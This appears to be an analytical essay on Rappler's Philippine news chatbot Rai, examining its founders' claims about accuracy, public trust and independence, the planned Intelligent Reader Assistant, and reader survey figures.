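Rappler's warning about other chatbots' unvetted sources is less persuasive than it was in 2024. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

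The stronger argument for a Philippine chatbot is that general assistants can miss local reporting. Suzgun and colleagues tested assistants on news questions in six languages, and every assistant did worst in Hindi, with an average score of 79%, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. The assistants wrote good Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet and so missed details in the local reporting. The study did not test Filipino or Cebuano. If general assistants miss Philippine reporting in the same way, searching a Philippine archive would give Rai an advantage, provided it can match a question in Cebuano to the right story.

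## What does Hapal say about trust and accuracy, and does the argument hold?

Hapal claims that Rai can help build public trust, as well as having an advantage in local reporting. At the launch in October 2024, he said that Rappler was "defining how newsrooms can harness data and AI to build public trust". He added that basing Rai on Rappler's rigorous journalism showed that AI could support truth against disinformation. GIJN understood him to be presenting Rai as a model for nonprofit newsrooms, though he referred to newsrooms in general. Rai had only just opened to readers, so his claims were predictions.

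### The DW Akademie interview

Hapal explained his reasons more fully in an undated interview with DW Akademie. It most likely took place in the eleven months after Rai's launch, because he describes Rai as a working chatbot and still hopes to bring other newsrooms onto Rappler's chat network, which three publishers joined in September 2025.

On accuracy, Hapal said that Rappler was limiting the data Rai uses "to avoid hallucinations", with a technique called GraphRAG. He describes two separate measures as one. Rappler limits the data by choosing which archive Rai may search, while GraphRAG helps Rai find the right material inside it, so either measure can fail while the other works.

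Hapal also said Rai gives users "a unique Filipino and Asian perspective" on world events. The Filipino part is easy to accept, but "Asian" is too broad. Philippine and Chinese newsrooms disagree even about what to call some of the disputed waters in the South China Sea, and Rai would answer from the Philippine side. A local perspective is a good reason to use Rai, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

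Hapal said newsrooms "must" become independent of platforms like Facebook. He knew that some American publishers had made deals with big technology companies, but thought Philippine publishers could not because the companies "are not interested". Rappler had many conversations with OpenAI during the aiDialogue project, but nothing concrete came of them.

Ressa had made a similar but more ambitious case in 2024. In the interview that GIJN republished, she said Rappler would "own our distribution", and she wanted four sites in other parts of the world to join its network by the end of the year. The three publishers that joined in September 2025 were all from the Philippines.

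This independence is limited, because another company's LLM still writes Rai's replies and Google's news programme supports the project that followed Rai. Rappler can switch LLM suppliers, but a newsroom of its size can't easily do without one. It can still gain control over how its journalism reaches readers, which was Hapal's main concern.

DW Akademie also asked Hapal what matters most in governing AI. He chose transparency: "We must be open about what data is used and what for." He said Rappler was "the first to publish an AI guideline". In its FAQ, Rappler claims only to have been the first newsroom in the Philippines to publish one.

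### The Intelligent Reader Assistant

By 2026 Hapal was working on the Intelligent Reader Assistant, a way to help readers who would never open the chatbot. In his article for JournalismAI, he complains that most news personalisation picks stories to win clicks, which leaves readers with many headlines and little background. He presents the assistant as the next step after the 2022 knowledge graph, a website organised by topic, and Rai.

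The assistant's context module explains unfamiliar people, agencies and events on the page where they appear. At the end of a story, the assistant recommends others based on what the reader has just read rather than on what is popular. Readers can follow a topic, and subscribers would also get a personal home page and a recap of what they missed.

JournalismAI chose Rappler and 11 other publishers from 373 applicants for the nine-month programme that supports this work, according to the announcement that MEXC republished. In the same announcement, Kaye Cabal, Rappler's head of community growth and development, says she hopes to build trust "that eventually leads to readers helping fund our journalism".

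Hapal bases the design on information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed at the Xerox PARC research centre in the late 1990s. They compared readers to animals following a scent to food. Readers look for cues that the next paragraph or click will be worth the effort, and they leave when the cues fade. Hapal thinks an unfamiliar name or legal term can be enough to make someone leave.

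Before building anything, Rappler surveyed 336 visitors to its site and another 100 registered users and subscribers. About two-thirds of readers said they needed more context "often" or "almost always" when reading complex stories. When they didn't get it, more than half left Rappler to look for it elsewhere, and about 8% gave up. Around 80% were interested in following topics, but most thought they could keep up with only one to three.

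It's plausible that readers want more context, but the figures are rough. Hapal doesn't say which survey each one comes from, and registered users and subscribers are probably more interested in Rappler than casual visitors are. He also writes that everyone who doesn't give up finds the background on "someone else's platform". That doesn't follow if only a little over half leave. The figures don't account for perhaps a third of the respondents, some of whom may search Rappler's own site.

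Hapal's other main figure is that only about 15% of sessions involve more than one page. Missing context may drive some readers away, but a reader who came for one fact and found it would also leave after one page. Hapal acknowledges this uncertainty, calling his ideas "still theories" and writing, "We could be proven wrong."

The planned test may not settle the matter. Hapal wants each feature to lead readers from a single article to a deeper understanding, but he plans to measure this by pageviews (users × sessions per user × views per session). This rewards clicks, which he criticises at the start of the article. A good context module could even lower pageviews, since a reader who learns from it what the Rome Statute is has less reason to open a second page. Pageviews also don't measure whether the assistant's explanations are accurate or whether readers trust them.

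The surveys also raise doubts about Rai, since many readers still went elsewhere for the kind of background it was built to give. Rai's place in the app, away from the article page, could explain this even if its answers are good.

### Advice to smaller newsrooms

A Rappler executive has also advised smaller newsrooms to start with manageable uses of AI, form partnerships with universities and technical experts, and make sure that journalists keep the skills to verify what AI produces. The advice appeared in *Smaller Newsrooms Can Adopt AI Through Partnerships, Rappler Data Chief Says*, on the Cambodian news site Kiripost.

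The article's summary attributes this advice to Rappler's "Chief Data Officer" without giving a name. This is probably Hapal, since the article's photo has the file name "keven_1" and Rappler's biography of him calls him "Kevin". The biography gives his title as head of data and innovation, but a promotion would explain the difference. Because a misspelt file name is weak confirmation, it is better to credit the advice to Rappler's data chief than to quote it as Hapal's.

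If trained journalists still need to check AI's answers, Rai's readers do too, and they usually have less time to do it and less practice.

Mendoza told GIJN that newsrooms should decide what a chatbot is for before building it, and that engineers should "not be left to themselves". Conversational chatbots are "not plug-and-play", she said, because they can make things up without the right guardrails. A small newsroom that borrows engineers from a university could easily leave them to work without editors, so it should give an editor a role from the start.

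### Does the argument hold?

Hapal has not set out his case as a formal argument, but his statements suggest this one:

1. Rappler's journalism is reliable.
2. Rai answers only from that journalism.
3. A chatbot that answers only from reliable sources gives reliable answers.
4. Reliable answers lead people to trust the newsroom more and help them to resist disinformation.
5. Therefore, a newsroom can build public trust and counter disinformation with a chatbot like Rai.

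The third premise fails whenever an LLM misreports a correct story, as the tools that Hagar and colleagues tested sometimes did. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU and BBC study, lists several kinds of inaccuracy besides fabricated facts, including answers that don't match their sources, outdated information, and mistakes about chronology, cause and scope.

*New sources of inaccuracy* attributes hallucinations partly to limits in a model's data and knowledge, and partly to how the model generates text and what its developers trained it to do well. Hapal's method deals mainly with the data.

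Hapal's best reply is that Rai only has to be more reliable than what readers would otherwise use. He said the data was limited to avoid hallucinations, but he didn't promise that this would always work. This weaker claim is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison of how Rai and a general assistant answer the same Philippine questions. Rappler went further than Hapal in the February 2026 announcement, which described Rai's knowledge graph as "ensuring responses are grounded in verified facts rather than hallucinated outputs".

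Hapal told DW Akademie that Rai was "largely" using information from Rappler's website, but in 2026 he wrote that it used "only Rappler's vetted journalism". If the first description is right, some of Rai's material comes from elsewhere, and a reader would want to know where.

The difference between "largely" and "only" probably has an innocent explanation. Rai also uses election datasets that Rappler's researchers have vetted, so "largely" may allow for those, and "journalism" may be shorthand for everything Rappler has checked. Rappler may also have tightened the system between the two statements, since GIJN reported that the latest version had strict guardrails against outside information. But "only" is still too strong. It may be accurate about what Rai searches, but what the LLM learned in training can still affect its answers.

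A Duterte supporter who thinks Rappler covered his presidency unfairly won't be reassured to learn that Rai's answers about it come from Rappler. Countering disinformation is even harder. Someone who has seen a false story must doubt it enough to open Rappler's app, ask Rai about it, and believe the reply, which the people most convinced by the story are least likely to do.

Refusals could make the distrust worse. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons learned from red teaming a newsbot* warns that users may blame an unexplained refusal on editorial bias, and then lose trust in both the chatbot and the news organisation. It recommends explaining refusals. Readers would have less reason to suspect bias if Rai replied that Rappler had published too little on the subject for it to answer, instead of only "I don't know".

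Hapal could answer that Rai doesn't need to win over Rappler's critics. It would be useful enough if it helped readers who already trust Rappler but now look elsewhere for background, and his surveys suggest there are many. That aim is reasonable but more modest than building public trust.

Rappler would probably need to work with other newsrooms to reach other readers. Philippine outlets already work together against disinformation. Chua describes a campaign that GMA Network, the country's largest media organisation, launched with more than 50 partners, including newsrooms, academic institutions and the election commission. A chatbot that searched several outlets' archives might appeal to people who would never ask Rappler.

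Greater trust is also good only if the answers are accurate. *New sources of inaccuracy* warns that a hallucination's authoritative tone may lead readers to trust it or read it less carefully. Rappler's name could strengthen this effect, because readers who trust its journalists may be less likely to check its chatbot. Rai could therefore increase trust in Rappler even while giving wrong answers, at least until readers noticed the errors.

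Rappler does fairly well by Hapal's standard of transparency. It tells readers which sources Rai uses, what kind of material it passes to the outside LLM, and that its researchers use their questions. But these disclosures don't show how often Rai gets answers wrong.

In its guidelines, Rappler promises "close monitoring and regular review" of its AI use, so it may already have some idea of how often Rai makes mistakes. It doesn't promise to publish what it finds. VERA Files published some of its testers' feedback on its chatbot, SEEK. It also released SEEK as a public beta, or unfinished test version, according to *VERA Files launches SEEK, an AI-powered chatbot* (Deogracias, 2025).

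In Hapal's defence, an error rate from Rappler would be another claim by Rappler about itself, and it could go out of date whenever the newsroom changed the LLM. The chat room may offer better evidence, because Rappler describes it as a place to ask questions "in the open". If Rai's replies appear there too, outsiders can check them, unlike a private chatbot's. Rappler could make checking easier by publishing a few hundred real questions, without readers' names, along with Rai's answers and an outside fact-checker's verdict on each.
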